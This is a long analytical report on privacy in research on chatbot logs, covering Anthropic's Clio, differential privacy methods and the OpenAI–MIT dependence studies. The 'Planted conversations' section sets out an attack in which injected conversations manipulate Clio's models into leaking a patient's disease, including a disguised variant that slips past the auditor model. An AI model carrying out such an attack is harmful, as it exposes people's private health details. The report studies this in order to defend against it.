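The lab linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the description had kept distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic doesn't consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the tool and the link reveals nothing about any of them. But the finding shows that specific wording can survive all of Clio's layers. Anthropic plans to change how it generates descriptions, try the lab's method itself on future releases, and substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

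Higher minimums would make it harder to study rare behaviour. Sharma and colleagues classified about 1 in 2,500 Claude conversations as showing severe reliance. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 100 such conversations, which could form their own cluster if the minimum were 50 but not if it were 500. Researchers could compensate by sampling more conversations, but this would cost more.

The audit is good evidence that the three studies didn't accidentally expose anyone in an obvious way. A specialist lab with two weeks and advanced AI had a better chance of identifying people than most curious readers would. But the lab received finished clusters, so it couldn't test what might have happened if someone had planted conversations beforehand.

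### Planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA* (to appear at NeurIPS), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio. They didn't attack Anthropic's live system or any real patients.

The researchers invented 100 patients and had Claude write a realistic medical conversation about each one, including the patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. They hid each conversation among 1,000 from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to find out the disease.

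To learn the patient's disease, the attacker planted conversations that were likely to join the patient's in a cluster and that manipulated Clio's models into revealing the disease in the cluster's description. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this because the planted conversations count towards it. A cluster can therefore be large enough to publish even if the patient's conversation is the only genuine one in it.

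A language model acting as the attacker guessed the right disease for 22% of patients without seeing any clusters. The table shows how much better the attacker did when different families of models ran Clio.

| Models running Clio | Right, using a simple text search | Right, using a language model | Patients for whom the confident attack gave an answer | Confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
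| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

In the first two columns of results, the attacker guessed for every patient, so some of the successes were luck. In the confident attack, the attacker answered only when a published description matched the patient and named a disease. With Claude, the attacker answered for only 17 patients but was right every time. This is more worrying than the 34%, because a blackmailer or an employer would know which answers to trust.

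The attacker could find private details because Clio's first layer, in which a Claude model summarised individual conversations, often kept them. The disease appeared in 49% of these summaries and the age in 22%. Tamkin and colleagues had found private information in only about 1.5% of summaries, but their auditor wouldn't normally count an age or a disease as identifying, and medical conversations are more likely than most to contain such details.

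The auditor performed even worse on the cluster descriptions. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the confident attack extracted diseases from 163 clusters across the four model families. The auditor flagged none and gave more than half a perfect score of 5. Its rationale was that the clusters contained no names or locations and that the ages and symptoms were common.

That score is defensible under the auditor's instructions. But Anthropic's 2026 threat model treats learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person as a harm, even if the published text never states the fact directly. By that standard, all 163 clusters were leaks. The auditor's instructions need to match the newer definition and include examples of ordinary details that together identify someone.

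Human reviewers might have noticed that some of these descriptions were oddly specific. Annamalai and colleagues therefore tried a disguised version of the attack. With Claude, only about 15% of the descriptions mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms, compared with 100% before. The attack still recovered the disease for 25 of the 100 patients, compared with 26 without the disguise.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the confident version recovered 26% of the diseases among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Its answers at 100,000 were all correct, but 2% is only two of the 100 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Anthropic's outside studies each used about 250,000 conversations, so the rate there would probably be lower.

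### Whether the attack is practical

When the researchers told Anthropic about the problem, the company acknowledged the risk but questioned whether an attack was feasible. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and restrictions on access to Clio.

Anthropic's threat model describes planting conversations as possible but extremely difficult, with the effort far out of proportion to the reward. The company announces the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight cluster, and pass automated and human review.

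Random sampling is probably the strongest of these defences. If people have 100 million conversations with Claude during the period and Anthropic samples 250,000, each conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Even if the attack worked 2% of the time when the target's conversation was in the sample, it would succeed only about once in 20,000 attempts overall. Planting more conversations wouldn't make Anthropic more likely to sample the target's. The risk is higher for someone who has discussed their illness in dozens of conversations, and an attacker who didn't care whom they exposed could try thousands of targets.

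Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic has now given outside researchers access and published their results. A researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know the details of a study in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic considered malicious researchers and outsiders who plant conversations only as separate threats. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that the need to send a huge number of conversations is weak protection, citing Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that attackers already operate at that scale.

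Anthropic is probably right that the risk to any one person in a single study is tiny. But its argument about timing is weaker for regular publications. The June 2026 Economic Index sampled conversations from every day, so someone who wanted to interfere with a similar edition wouldn't need to guess the dates.

The disagreement is partly about what an audit is for. The ICO's approach is based on what a real intruder is reasonably likely to do. Annamalai and colleagues think audits are most informative when they assume an attacker stronger than any that seems practical today, since attacks tend to get easier. Anthropic could answer much of the question by planting invented patients and attackers in its own system and checking whether the results expose the patients. Formal methods such as differential privacy would limit what anyone could learn from one conversation, however many others they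 planted, but would make the results less detailed.

### Inference from redacted histories

Some researchers would prefer redacted conversations to summaries because they could then check the findings themselves. But a long conversation history can reveal a lot about a person even after the obvious identifying details are removed.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model removed messages in which people declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then inferred each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

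The researchers measured the model's accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when the model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it. They compared the model with a simpler statistical method and with always choosing the most common answer.

| Characteristic | Language model | Simpler method | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
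| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For at least half of the people whose country or gender the model inferred correctly, the first 5% of their messages was enough. Age was much harder to infer, and the model did only slightly better than the simpler method.

The result for country is less surprising because the filter targeted declarations about the person, not mentions of places. The paper's introduction says the researchers also removed names and places, but its methods section describes software that flagged them only for a separate count of disclosures, so references to Lagos or to prices in rupees may have remained. Writing in Portuguese also revealed many Brazilians' country. The study is strong evidence that removing personal declarations isn't enough, but weaker evidence about what a thorough redaction would leave behind.

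The model's mistakes could also harm people, because someone using such a model to identify a person might confidently pick the wrong one. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It placed many Pakistani users in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills.

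Someone's country, gender and age group don't identify them, but they narrow down who it could be, and a long conversation history contains many other clues. The EDPB warns that the more details a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. Clio's published clusters avoid this problem because they don't show which conversations came from the same person.

That also makes them much less useful for studying dependence. To find out whether the tenant from earlier has stopped checking her leases, a researcher would need to link her conversations over two years. Anthropic says it would revisit its threat model before supporting research that follows people over time. A company could analyse such histories internally and publish only totals, but outside researchers would have to trust its analysis.

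## Differential privacy for conversation data

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record can affect published results. It barely reduces the accuracy of a simple count of conversations. The loss of accuracy is much greater if the company wants detailed descriptions of what people talk about, or to protect everything a person has said instead of one conversation at a time.

### The definition

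Suppose a company could run the same analysis, *M*, on either of two collections of conversations, *x* and *x′*, which are identical except that one of them has an extra conversation. The analysis involves some randomness, so its results vary from run to run. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the following holds for every such pair of collections and every set of possible results, *E*:

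$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If both ε and δ were zero, privacy would be perfect, but the results would be useless because they couldn't depend on the conversations at all.

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that the data include the conversation in which the headteacher on a small island asked for help to stop drinking. If δ is zero, seeing the results could raise this to at most 51% at ε = 0.04, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. Most readers would learn far less than these worst cases, but a guarantee with a large ε doesn't rule out a reader becoming almost certain.

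The allowance δ must also be tiny. With a δ of 1 in 1,000, a company could publish each conversation in full with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and still meet the definition. In a collection of a million conversations, that would expose about 1,000. Cohen and colleagues use a δ of one in a million in their tests of Calliope, Google's system for finding topics without embeddings.

### Noise and the privacy budget

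The randomness usually comes from adding noise to a number before publishing it. The amount depends on the number's sensitivity, which is the most that one record could change it. For a count of conversations, the sensitivity is 1. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and has a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is:

$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}$$

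At ε = 1, the noise in a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the published count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time.

If the company published the same count 100 times with fresh noise each time, a reader could average the results and recover the true number. Each release therefore uses up part of a privacy budget, and the ε values of analyses that use the same records add up, so 100 releases at ε = 1 each could bring the total to ε = 100.

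Two rules limit how much of the privacy budget is used. When analyses cover separate groups of records, their privacy losses don't add up, because each record affects only one analysis. Further work on results that are already private uses no more of the budget, so a language model can rewrite a table of noisy counts any number of times.

### How Urania works

Liu and colleagues designed Urania to produce descriptions like Clio's with a formal privacy guarantee. Like Clio, it first summarises and embeds each conversation. It then finds the cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds noise. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but keeps those assignments secret.

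Next, Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and drops any cluster whose noisy count is below a threshold. Noise can push even an empty cluster over the threshold. Urania gives such a cluster random keywords, so a few of the published clusters may not correspond to any real conversations.

For each remaining cluster, a model labels each conversation in a sample with up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword was chosen, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. A model that is given only these keywords then writes the cluster's title and description.

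The keyword list could itself reveal private information, such as a rare surname. Liu and colleagues tried taking the list from public WildChat conversations. They also tried building it from the private conversations, keeping only words whose noisy counts passed a threshold.

This design protects people even if the models don't follow their instructions. An attacker could plant a conversation that tells the model to reveal every illness it reads about, and Annamalai and colleagues showed that such attacks can work on Clio. In Urania, the planted conversation can contribute at most five misleading keywords at the keyword stage. A patient's real conversation can also add at most one to each of five counts, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. The model that writes the description never receives a conversation, so it has no private details to reveal.

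The total budget is the sum of the budgets for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_{\text{clustering}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sizes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{keywords}}$$

Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so counting keywords in thousands of clusters uses no more of the privacy budget than counting them in one. If the keyword list is also built from private conversations, building it requires additional budget.

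### What the protection costs

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared it with their simplified, non-private version of Clio. The total privacy budgets below include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. Topic overlap is the share of the non-private version's topics that also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Liu and colleagues' label | Total ε | Topic overlap | Comparisons in which a model judge preferred Urania |
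|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 0.907 | Not reported |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

The number of clusters Urania produced fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of its four private settings to about 300 at the strongest. Even the "high privacy" setting has a total ε of 5, at which the neighbour could in theory become 99.3% sure about the headteacher. Urania therefore lost most of the topics before its guarantee became strong.

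The losses are probably uneven across topics. Between the two weakest private settings, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic overlap fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering drops certain types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

The judges' preferences seem to contradict this. Model judges preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons across all the private settings, including tests of other keyword lists. But they were mostly choosing between two bad summaries. When a model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, Urania's and the ones they were compared with both averaged below 1.4, perhaps because a label for a whole cluster rarely describes any one conversation well.

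Some of Urania's labels are clearly worse than the non-private version's. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private version put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. Urania could easily miss a habit such as asking an assistant to approve every decision, because few people would think to put it on a list of 200 keywords.

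Liu and colleagues also tested whether the summaries revealed a sensitive conversation hidden among 99 others. A simple detector scored 0.53 on Urania and 0.58 on the non-private version (0.5 is no better than guessing). With only 200 runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The test also used ε = 21, at which the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. When ε is small, the proof is a much better reason to trust Urania than this test.

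Much of the loss comes from the noisy clustering, which leaves some cluster centres far from any real conversations. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in Calliope by adding noise to keyword counts and having a model propose topics from the keywords that survive. With a tight privacy budget, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader. If none survive, the model makes up plausible topics from its general knowledge. A reader could mistake these topics for a finding about users, so the company should also publish how many keywords survived.

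### SHIP and questions chosen in advance

Researchers who already know their questions may not need clusters. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of questions and identifies which attributes of a conversation would answer them, such as the user's intent, the topic and the assistant's strategy. It then creates at most three levels of categories for each attribute. It keeps categories common enough to pass a noisy threshold, and a model suggests others that the noise may have hidden.

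A model then classifies every conversation, and SHIP produces a table of invented records with roughly the same patterns as the real ones. Analysts can query this table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget. Unlike Urania's clusters, the table preserves relationships between attributes. For example, analysts could use it to estimate how often the assistant disagreed with people who wanted reassurance about a relationship.

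Chen and colleagues tested the methods on 300 factual questions about WildChat, with δ set at less than one in a million. At ε = 1, accuracy was 63.0% for SHIP and 6.0% for Urania. A simpler method, which used a single level of categories for each attribute, reached 45.3%.

The comparison gives SHIP an advantage, because Urania is designed to find themes that nobody has asked about. The correct answers for WildChat also came from a model that sorted conversations into a three-level hierarchy much like SHIP's. But SHIP still did better on 10,000 invented conversations whose true categories the researchers knew, with 71.3% correct against Urania's 3.3%. SHIP is probably the better choice for measuring a behaviour that researchers have already defined.

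A larger privacy budget didn't improve SHIP's accuracy on WildChat. Accuracy was 53.3% at ε = 5 and 58.7% at ε = 10, both lower than at ε = 1. Random variation between runs may explain the drop, but privacy noise was not the main source of error. Poor categories and misclassified conversations may have mattered more.

SHIP also handles sequences poorly. In a test on conversations that moved through several topics, it reported too many short sequences and missed the long ones, even at ε = 10, because it treats each complete sequence as a separate category and most long sequences are rare. This could matter for research on dependence, where researchers might look for a user who asks for advice, objects, gives in and then asks about the next decision. A single yes-or-no question, such as whether the user dropped an objection without getting new information, would be much easier to measure.

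### Google's study of image requests

Google has used Urania on real conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied requests to create or edit images with Gemini's Nano Banana models. They sorted 2.1 million conversations from 90 days in early 2026 into about 800 clusters in five categories, such as marketing and education. They also had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. The total privacy budget was at most ε = 0.04 with δ = 0, a far stronger guarantee than in Liu and colleagues' tests.

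Random sampling probably helped to make such a small ε possible. If a reader doesn't know whether a conversation was in the sample, the results reveal less about it. When each conversation has a probability *r* of being sampled, and the analysis of the sample has a budget of ε<sub>sample</sub>, the guarantee for the whole collection is:

$$\varepsilon = \ln\left(1 + r\left(e^{\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}} - 1\right)\right)$$

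If Google had sampled one conversation in 1,000, an analysis with an ε of 3.7 on that sample would have given an overall ε of just under 0.04.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues found that image tools have many uses beyond viral trends, including floor plans, product photographs and diagrams for schoolwork. Nearly 80% of the social and viral conversations involved pictures of people, and jokes and memes were surprisingly rare. In those conversations, people wrote a new full prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. For scientific and academic illustrations, most users whose role the model could identify were students or individual researchers.

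The study also ranks countries by how often users made certain requests. Users gave precise instructions about where to put things in 32.2% of conversations in Malaysia, 28.2% in Germany and 28.1% in the United States. The study describes its results as directional, so the difference between Germany and the United States is probably not meaningful.

The researchers couldn't check the model's labels by reading conversations, and a small ε is not evidence that the labels are right. They also couldn't tell whether two conversations came from the same person, so the study can't show whether anyone's habits changed. The study is still good evidence that a company can publish broad patterns of use under a strong privacy guarantee.

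### Protecting conversations or people

Urania, Calliope and Google's image study all protect single conversations. Someone with many conversations gets weaker protection because the limits for each one add up. At ε = 0.04, a person with ten conversations in the collection has a combined limit of 0.4, which could raise a reader's 50% suspicion to at most 60%. With 100 conversations, the limit is 4 and the suspicion could reach 98%. At ε = 1, 100 conversations have a combined limit of 100, which gives no real protection.

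The people with the most conversations have the weakest protection, and they may include those who depend most on an assistant. A study of dependence may therefore give the least protection to the people it most concerns.

To protect people equally, a company has to limit how much each person can contribute. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds up each person's contributions to a fixed list of concepts and scales down any total above a cap. In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews, Razeghi capped each reviewer's total at the equivalent of one review. The two methods that added noise to every concept captured nearly all of the weight of the ten biggest themes. In a separate test that protected single reviews or complaints, a rare theme planted in the data seldom appeared in the results.

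The cap on each person's contribution is hard to choose. A cap that is too low removes real data and biases the results, while one that is too high adds unnecessary noise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that has analysed transcripts from the company's Recorder app. The system picks a cap automatically, aiming for a level that about 83% of contributors don't exceed. If a company did this with people's AI conversations, it would cut data from the heaviest 17% or so of users and could seriously underestimate dependence.

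The Recorder system currently applies its privacy guarantee separately to each upload a device makes. Cheu and colleagues plan to let analysts protect larger units, such as all of one person's uploads in a week. That would be an improvement, but a person who used the app all year would still have 52 separate weekly limits on privacy loss, which add up.

### Rare harms

The choice of what to protect matters most for rare behaviour. Sharma and colleagues reported severe belief distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. A pattern at that rate would appear about 192 times in a sample of 250,000 conversations. The table shows what a company might publish at ε = 1.

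| What the company protects | Most that it can change the count | Standard deviation of the noise | Range of published counts, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 1.4 | 189 to 195 |
| One person with up to 100 conversations | 100 | 141 | −108 to 492 |

When the company protects single conversations, the noise hardly matters. Chance differences between samples would have a standard deviation of about 14, ten times that of the noise. Classification errors could also matter more than the noise.

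When differential privacy protects people, the count becomes nearly useless. A published figure of 192 could mean there were no cases or more than twice that many. A larger sample would help if the cap stayed at 100. A sample of 25 million conversations would contain about 19,000 cases, and noise of 141 would be less than 1% of that total.

The company could add less noise by counting people instead of conversations. If it publishes how many people had at least one severe conversation, each person can change the count by at most 1, so the noise falls back to 1.4. Comparing this count with the number of severe conversations would also show whether those conversations came from many people or only a few.

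Differential privacy works less well when researchers ask many questions. If they ask 21 yes-or-no questions about each person and divide a total privacy budget (ε) of 1 equally between them, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 30, which could easily hide a group of a few dozen people. Researchers who want to measure a rare harm should therefore choose a few questions and give them most of the budget.

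### Change over time

Tracking a trend is fairly easy if the company protects only single conversations. Because each conversation happens in one month, the company can publish a count every month at ε = 1 without the privacy budgets adding up. Suppose the number of severe cases rises by 20%, from 192 to 230. The noise added for privacy has a standard deviation of only 2 in the difference, compared with about 21 for sampling variation. Sampling more conversations would therefore help much more than weakening the privacy protection.

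Protecting people is harder because the same people come back every month. If each person could contribute up to 100 conversations a month, the noise in the difference between two monthly counts would have a standard deviation of 200 at ε = 1 per month, enough to hide even a doubling. Twelve monthly reports would also add up to a total ε of 12. To keep the year's total at 1, the company would have to add 12 times as much noise to each report, giving a standard deviation of about 17 for a count of people and 1,700 for a count of conversations.

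Razeghi points out that Urania's clusters, like Clio's, are hard to compare from one year to the next. Using the same list of concepts every year avoids this problem but misses new habits that aren't on the list. How to keep adding new topics without using up the privacy budget is an open problem, according to Cohen and colleagues.

The most useful result for studying dependence would be a count of people whose conversations over two years suggest they stopped questioning the assistant's advice. Each person could change that count by at most 1, so the noise at ε = 1 would again be only 1.4.

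The company would still have to keep and link years of private conversations, and differential privacy protects only what the company publishes. Cheu and colleagues' system partly solves this problem. Devices encrypt the data before uploading it, and special hardware decrypts it only for programs that outsiders can inspect, so the company's staff see only the noisy results. The researchers acknowledge that the system could still leak information through, for example, the size of the encrypted files or the time taken to process them.

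## Joining usage data to surveys and randomised trials

Even a complete record of someone's conversations with an assistant wouldn't show whether she is lonely, how often she sees her friends or how well she copes without the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore surveyed users about their lives and joined the answers to usage data. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have also run a trial that randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT. These studies provide good evidence that a small group of people accounts for much of the emotional use of ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that AI has made anyone lonelier or more dependent.

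The same words can come from people in different situations. A widower who speaks to nobody else all week might tell an assistant "thank you for being here", and so might a polite student with plenty of friends. The log also lacks basic facts about users. Phang and colleagues wanted to account for users' gender and previous experience with AI, but ChatGPT didn't collect either.

### Linking survey answers to conversations

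In November 2024, OpenAI offered some ChatGPT users a pop-up survey and stored each person's answers with the internal code for their account. Software also labelled conversations, for example as seeking support or not, and stored the labels with the same code but without the text. By matching the codes, the researchers could compare how often each label applied to people who gave different answers, such as those who considered ChatGPT a friend and those who didn't, without having to read any chats.

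The joined table is still sensitive because one row might show that a user considers ChatGPT a friend and seeks comfort in 40% of her conversations, which reveals more than either fact alone. Phang and colleagues didn't connect the codes to any other information about these users, and they published only results for groups.

For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic similarly matched about 9,700 survey responses to usage between mid-May and early June, sampling up to 20 sessions per person. That is enough to tell whether someone mostly writes code, but it can miss an occasional habit. If a person hands Claude a decision in one session out of ten, a random sample of 20 sessions will miss the habit 12% of the time, and a sample of five, the minimum for inclusion, 59% of the time. Errors like these tend to make real relationships between usage and survey answers harder to detect.

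The survey respondents who delegated most to Claude also felt that their skills were growing in value. They may be right, but someone who was losing a skill without noticing could give the same answer, so a survey can't replace a test of what people can do alone.

### OpenAI's classifiers for emotional cues

OpenAI labelled the conversations with 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers test for loneliness, vulnerability, problems with self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. Twenty narrower ones test for specific cues, such as a user seeking comfort or the assistant calling someone "sweetie". To save computation, a narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one has returned yes.

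Some of the questions are easy to trigger. One is about affectionate or appreciative language, so it could flag both the widower and the student. Under another, "You always know how to make me feel better" counts as a sign that the user attributes human qualities to the chatbot, but many people would say that without believing the chatbot is anything like a person.

Long conversations are also more likely to trigger a classifier by mistake. In the trial data, a single flagged message flagged the whole conversation. When Phang and colleagues adjusted for this, the heaviest users' rates fell relative to everyone else's, but heavier users still triggered the classifiers more often. For the platform data, the model classified each conversation as a whole, so errors on individual messages did not accumulate.

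The published validation of the classifiers is limited. Phang and colleagues checked each one against a small set of OpenAI's own examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics rather than precise accounts of individual conversations. The survey provides better evidence. Among about 400 heavy users who answered it and had enough conversations in English, those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had conversations that triggered the classifiers more often.

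This suggests that the labels capture a real difference between groups. It doesn't show how many flagged people are dependent or how many dependent people the classifiers miss. A user who feels ashamed of relying on ChatGPT might hide it from both the chatbot and the survey.

### The platform study and its heavy users

Sources describe the size of the platform study differently. OpenAI ran roughly 36 million classifications on over 3 million conversations, or about 12 per conversation. Its announcement refers to nearly 40 million "interactions", which are probably those classifications. Some sources also give a figure of 4 million, which appears in neither the paper nor the announcement. Mistaking the 40 million for conversations would make the study seem about 13 times as large as it was.

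The conversations all came from Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. OpenAI studied a random sample of users and a group of heavy users, meaning anyone who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Once someone qualified as a heavy user, the researchers followed them until the study ended.

The survey drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from heavy users. The differences between the groups were small. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but most people in both groups reported neither. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, where the voice feature was first available. It also missed anyone who closed the pop-up.

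Phang and colleagues examined how emotional use varied among the roughly 6,000 heavy users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, most of these users had fewer than 1% of their conversations flagged, or none. The top tenth had conversations flagged regularly, and a few had more than half of theirs flagged.

The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the people who most often sought support weren't necessarily the people ChatGPT most often called by pet names. Emotional users may form several small groups that only partly overlap, rather than one group. An average over all users would hide them either way.

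OpenAI concluded that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. This is reasonable, because most conversations contained no emotional cues even though the study covered voice use, where such cues are relatively common. In a separate analysis of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. But "rare" refers to conversations, and the study's heavy users can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users depend on it emotionally, because OpenAI selected them for using it so much.

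OpenAI also followed the heavy users for up to three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most of the lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a minority rose. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy users generally become more emotional with ChatGPT over time.

However, people entered the group only after becoming heavy users, which Phang and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the results. If someone grew attached to ChatGPT in September and qualified in November, the study would miss the period when the attachment formed. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a rise came from the chatbot or from something else in the person's life, such as a divorce.

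### The design of the OpenAI–MIT trial

The researchers could use the trial to answer some questions that they couldn't answer with the platform data, because they decided how participants would use ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. Participants received special ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o and agreed to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who finished received $100.

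The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes. One group typed, another talked to a voice instructed to be formal and emotionally distant, and a third talked to a voice instructed to be spirited and expressive. People in the voice groups could also type, because the researchers could not turn typing off.

The researchers also randomly assigned each person a type of conversation. Some received a personal prompt every day, such as one asking for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others received impersonal prompts, such as one about how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. The three modes and three types of conversation made nine combinations, each with about 109 people at the end.

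The study measured four outcomes with questionnaires:

| Outcome | What it covers | Scale | Average at first measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling lonely or isolated | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Socialisation | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that causes harm | 1 to 5 | 1.20 |

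None of these measures epistemic dependence. Someone who let ChatGPT make all her financial decisions might score very low on emotional dependence if she felt no distress when it was unavailable. The participants first completed the questionnaires on dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot, so the trial couldn't measure any change during that week.

### The effects of voice and conversation type

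Fang and colleagues used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how each outcome differed between groups while holding constant people's earlier score on the same outcome, their age and gender, and how long they used ChatGPT each day. In the table below, negative numbers mean less loneliness, dependence or problematic use than in the comparison group. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

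| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 (p = 0.005) | −0.07 (p = 0.0002) | −0.03 (p = 0.001) |
| Expressive voice against text | −0.03 (p = 0.02) | −0.11 (p < 0.0001) | −0.04 (p = 0.0001) |
| Personal against open-ended conversations | +0.03 (p = 0.02) | −0.06 (p = 0.004) | −0.03 (p = 0.0007) |

The differences are tiny. If the coefficients are in scale points, the largest difference is about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The estimates are also fairly uncertain. For the neutral voice, the p-values imply 95% ranges of about −0.07 to −0.01 for loneliness and about −0.11 to −0.03 for emotional dependence.

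The loneliness results are the least secure. The trial compared two voices with text, and two types of prompt with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes. That makes 16 comparisons, some of which could look significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003. Most of the results for dependence and problematic use would meet that threshold, but none of the loneliness results would.

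Adjusting for time can bias even the comparison between voice and text, despite random assignment. People in the text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the expressive one. If an expressive voice leads someone to chat for six minutes instead of four, the regression would compare him with someone who types for six minutes without that encouragement, and who may already be more drawn to chatbots. Text could then look worse than voice even if the mode had no effect on how either person felt.

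Comparing the groups as randomised would avoid this problem. Phang and colleagues chart the average changes for each group, but the results in the table come from the adjusted regression. Those results are therefore weaker evidence about voice than an unadjusted comparison with the same p-values would be.

The trial is more convincing about why voice conversations on the platform contained more emotional cues. When people were randomly assigned to use voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional, and text conversations had the most cues per message. The most likely explanation for the platform pattern is that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

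### Why time spent is not a causal result

Across all nine groups, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier (coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and had higher scores for emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). All p-values were below 0.0001. But the participants, not the researchers, chose how far to go beyond the five-minute minimum set for everyone. Their daily averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes.

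News reports are therefore wrong if they present the trial as proof that more time with ChatGPT makes people lonelier. Fang and colleagues encourage this mistake by writing in a heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness, although they call the relationship a correlation elsewhere, as do OpenAI and MIT in their joint announcement. The researchers' preregistered questions concerned only voice and personal conversation.

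Causation could easily run the other way. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. Adjusting for starting scores helps with this, but it can't account for events during the trial. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night.

The same caution applies to the finding that voice becomes less beneficial with heavy use. Among people who used ChatGPT for longer, those with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those who typed. The trial randomised who got the neutral voice, but not how long they used it. Long use of a neutral voice may be bad for people, or the people who keep talking to one for half an hour may be unusual.

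On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

### Attrition and other limits of the trial

The researchers recruited 2,539 people, but only 981 (39%) completed the trial. To count as completers, participants had to fill in all the main surveys, never miss the daily survey for more than three days in a row, and have at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. The results therefore exclude anyone who quit early, such as a person who disliked the neutral voice and stopped after a week.

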